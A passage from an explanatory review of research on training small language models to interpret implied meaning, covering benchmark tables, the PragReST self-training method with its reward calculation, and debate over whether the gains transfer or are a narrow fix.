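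The table gives average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and here give "yes" and "no" items equal weight.

| Model | Before training | Supervised, labels | Preference, labels | Supervised, with reasoning | Preference, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 56.5 | 44.8 | 67.9 | 82.3 | 81.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 70.9 | 71.4 | 80.8 | 78.4 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 69.6 | 82.2 | 88.5 | 93.3 | 84.2 |

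When the training examples contained only labels, preference training beat supervised fine-tuning in every case, as the 2024 result would predict. When the examples included reasoning, supervised fine-tuning did much better than preference training for Gemma, about as well for Llama and worse for Qwen. The better method therefore depends on the model and on whether the training examples include reasoning.

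Sravanthi and colleagues report that adding reasoning raised scores by 11 points on average. More than half of that gain comes from one comparison between the two supervised versions of Llama, where training on labels had made the model worse.

They also tested whether Gemma's training carried over to other tasks. After supervised training with reasoning, its score for working out what an expression refers to rose from 15.8 to 69.3, and its score on presupposition rose from 17.4 to 44.3. Its scores on two tests of figurative language rose by less than two points. The scores that rose most started so low that the untrained model may have had trouble with the task format. Asking the untrained model to write out its reasoning would show how much of the improvement required training. Gemma also improved on Ruis and colleagues' items, but this was not a clean test of transfer, because the training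 data included new replies to the same questions.

Supervised fine-tuning on labels alone lowered some of Gemma's scores on other tasks, from 15.8 to 4.3 on the reference task and from 75.7 to 69.4 on one of the figurative tests. Sato and colleagues prefer prompting to further training partly because of such risks.

### How PragReST works

Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, had models write their own training material, without human labels or help from a stronger model. The method borrows the central idea of the Rational Speech Acts model, that a listener should compare what a speaker said with what she could have said. It has six steps:

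1. The model lists 1,000 everyday topics, such as healthy meal prep. For each topic, it writes six items, one for each of six areas of pragmatics. An item has a scenario, a question and a short answer.
2. The same model judges whether each item is sound and requires pragmatic interpretation. The researchers keep the half with the largest margin, p(yes) − p(no), which leaves 3,000 items.
3. The model answers these questions with the help of a script. The script tells it to reason, "If the speaker had intended X, they would likely have said Y," and to infer a different meaning from what the speaker said instead.
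4. The original model compares each new answer with the answer written for the item. The researchers keep the responses with a margin above 0.8.
5. They delete the script from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the responses, so that it learns to reason this way without instructions.
6. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each question. Each answer earns 2 points for being correct and up to 1 for its format, and training makes the better answers more likely.

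In one PragMega item, Paul is late for an interview. While cleaning his shoes, he tells his wife that he wants to wear his blue shirt, but it is very creased. The reader should reason that Paul would probably have said so if he had decided to wear another shirt. Instead, he mentions the problem to someone who could fix it, which suggests that he wants her to iron the shirt.

The reinforcement step compares each answer's reward, R, with those of the other seven:

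advantage = (R − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Suppose all eight answers have the right format and two are correct. The correct answers then get a reward of 3 and the rest get 1, so the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so Park and colleagues drop such questions.

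The same model writes the questions, supplies the answers and grades them, which is the method's obvious weakness. The model's grades matched the researchers' on 80 of 100 examples. If the model consistently misunderstands some kind of remark, this training can't reliably correct the mistake and could reinforce it. The gains therefore probably come mostly from getting the model to use abilities it already had.

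### What improved

To separate the script's effect from that of extra practice, Park and colleagues trained another copy of each model with a script that gave general advice about pragmatics but no comparison with alternatives. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. MetoQA, which comes from PUB, tests whether a model can identify what an expression stands for, such as a sailor for "blue jacket".

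| Test | Before training | General script | PragReST | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Ruis and colleagues' items | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| MetoQA | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

PragReST raised the average by 5.5 points and the general script raised it by 3.0, so more than half the gain did not depend on comparing alternatives. The evidence that PragReST's script works better than the general one comes mainly from MetoQA. On PragMega, the two versions seem to differ by only two items. Park and colleagues trained the PragReST version three times, and it averaged 85.1% on Ruis and colleagues' items, less than a point above the single run with the general script. On ALTPRAG, the three runs averaged 8.00, and the general script scored 8.07.

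There is stronger evidence for this kind of practice in general. PragReST raised average accuracy by 5.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 5.3 for Google's Gemma-4-E4B and 6.7 for GPT-OSS-20B. After training, Qwen3-8B scored 80.5% on PragMega, almost as high as the 14-billion-parameter model without that training.

### Transfer and side effects

PragReST's training items did not come from any of the tests, so its gains show some transfer to new wording. But the training covered implicature, metaphor and indirect requests, the same phenomena the tests cover.

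Courtroom cross-examination is a more distant test of transfer because the speakers are not cooperating. In one exchange, a lawyer asks whether the defendant gave a taped interview voluntarily and without a lawyer, and the witness says, "Yes," which is clear and relevant but helps the other side. Park and colleagues measured the correlation between models' and people's judgments of such answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. PragReST raised Qwen3-14B's correlation from 0.047 to 0.062 on answers that hurt the witness's own side, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.132 to 0.051 on answers that helped it. The correlations were weak both before and after training, so they are not good evidence that the training transfers to cross-examination.

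On PragMega, literal readings across the Qwen3 models fell from 30 to 15 after training and missed intentions fell from 40 to 22, but inferences that the text didn't support did not decrease. Training a model to look for hidden meanings evidently does not teach it to avoid unsupported inferences.

Park and colleagues found little sign of harm to other abilities. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, Qwen3-8B lost about one point and Qwen3-14B gained about two. The mathematics scores barely changed, but a problem counted as solved if any of eight tries was right, which can hide a large loss of reliability.

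Park and colleagues also retested the two earlier methods on Qwen3. The method from the 2024 study, trained on Social IQa, lowered PragMega scores by about six points for the 8-billion-parameter model and four for the 14-billion-parameter model. Sravanthi and colleagues' method raised the smaller model's score on Ruis and colleagues' items, which resemble its training data, but lowered its score on PragMega. Park and colleagues had to adapt both methods to models that reason before answering, so the originals might have done better. Even so, neither method appears to help newer models without also lowering some scores.

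### A passing limit or a narrow fix

For short remarks with a few possible answers, the evidence mostly supports the view that the gap was a temporary weakness of small or untuned models. Base models improved at a small fraction of GPT-3's size, a 14-billion-parameter model scored within a point of people on three tests, and Gemini-3.5-Flash got nearly all of the short English items in PILAPS right.

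The opposing reading is that training fixes the patterns researchers test but leaves the underlying weakness. Kurch, Ryzhova and Demberg, in *Large language models fail to derive atypicality inferences in a human-like manner*, studied what people infer when a speaker mentions something too obvious to need saying. For instance, a listener who hears that Mary went shopping and paid the cashier may wonder whether she usually pays. Models failed to draw such inferences reliably without examples. Some seemed to succeed with examples, but Kurch and colleagues attribute this to shallow pattern matching. The models they tested are now old, but the retests of the earlier training methods on Qwen3 also fit this account.

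This is a convincing description of small models tuned on one narrow dataset. It is harder to apply to the strongest commercial models, because outsiders don't know what those models were trained on. Their remaining errors are also of a different kind. GPT-5.4 missed about half of the presence constraints in CORE-100. A model could become excellent at irony and still be no better at noticing that a car has to be at the car wash. None of these training studies tested hidden constraints.

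Researchers could test the two readings more fairly by training a copy of an open model on implied meaning. They would then test both versions on literal remarks, implicatures that the speaker later cancels, and matched questions with and without a hidden constraint. If the trained copy improved only on nonliteral remarks, that would suggest a narrow fix.
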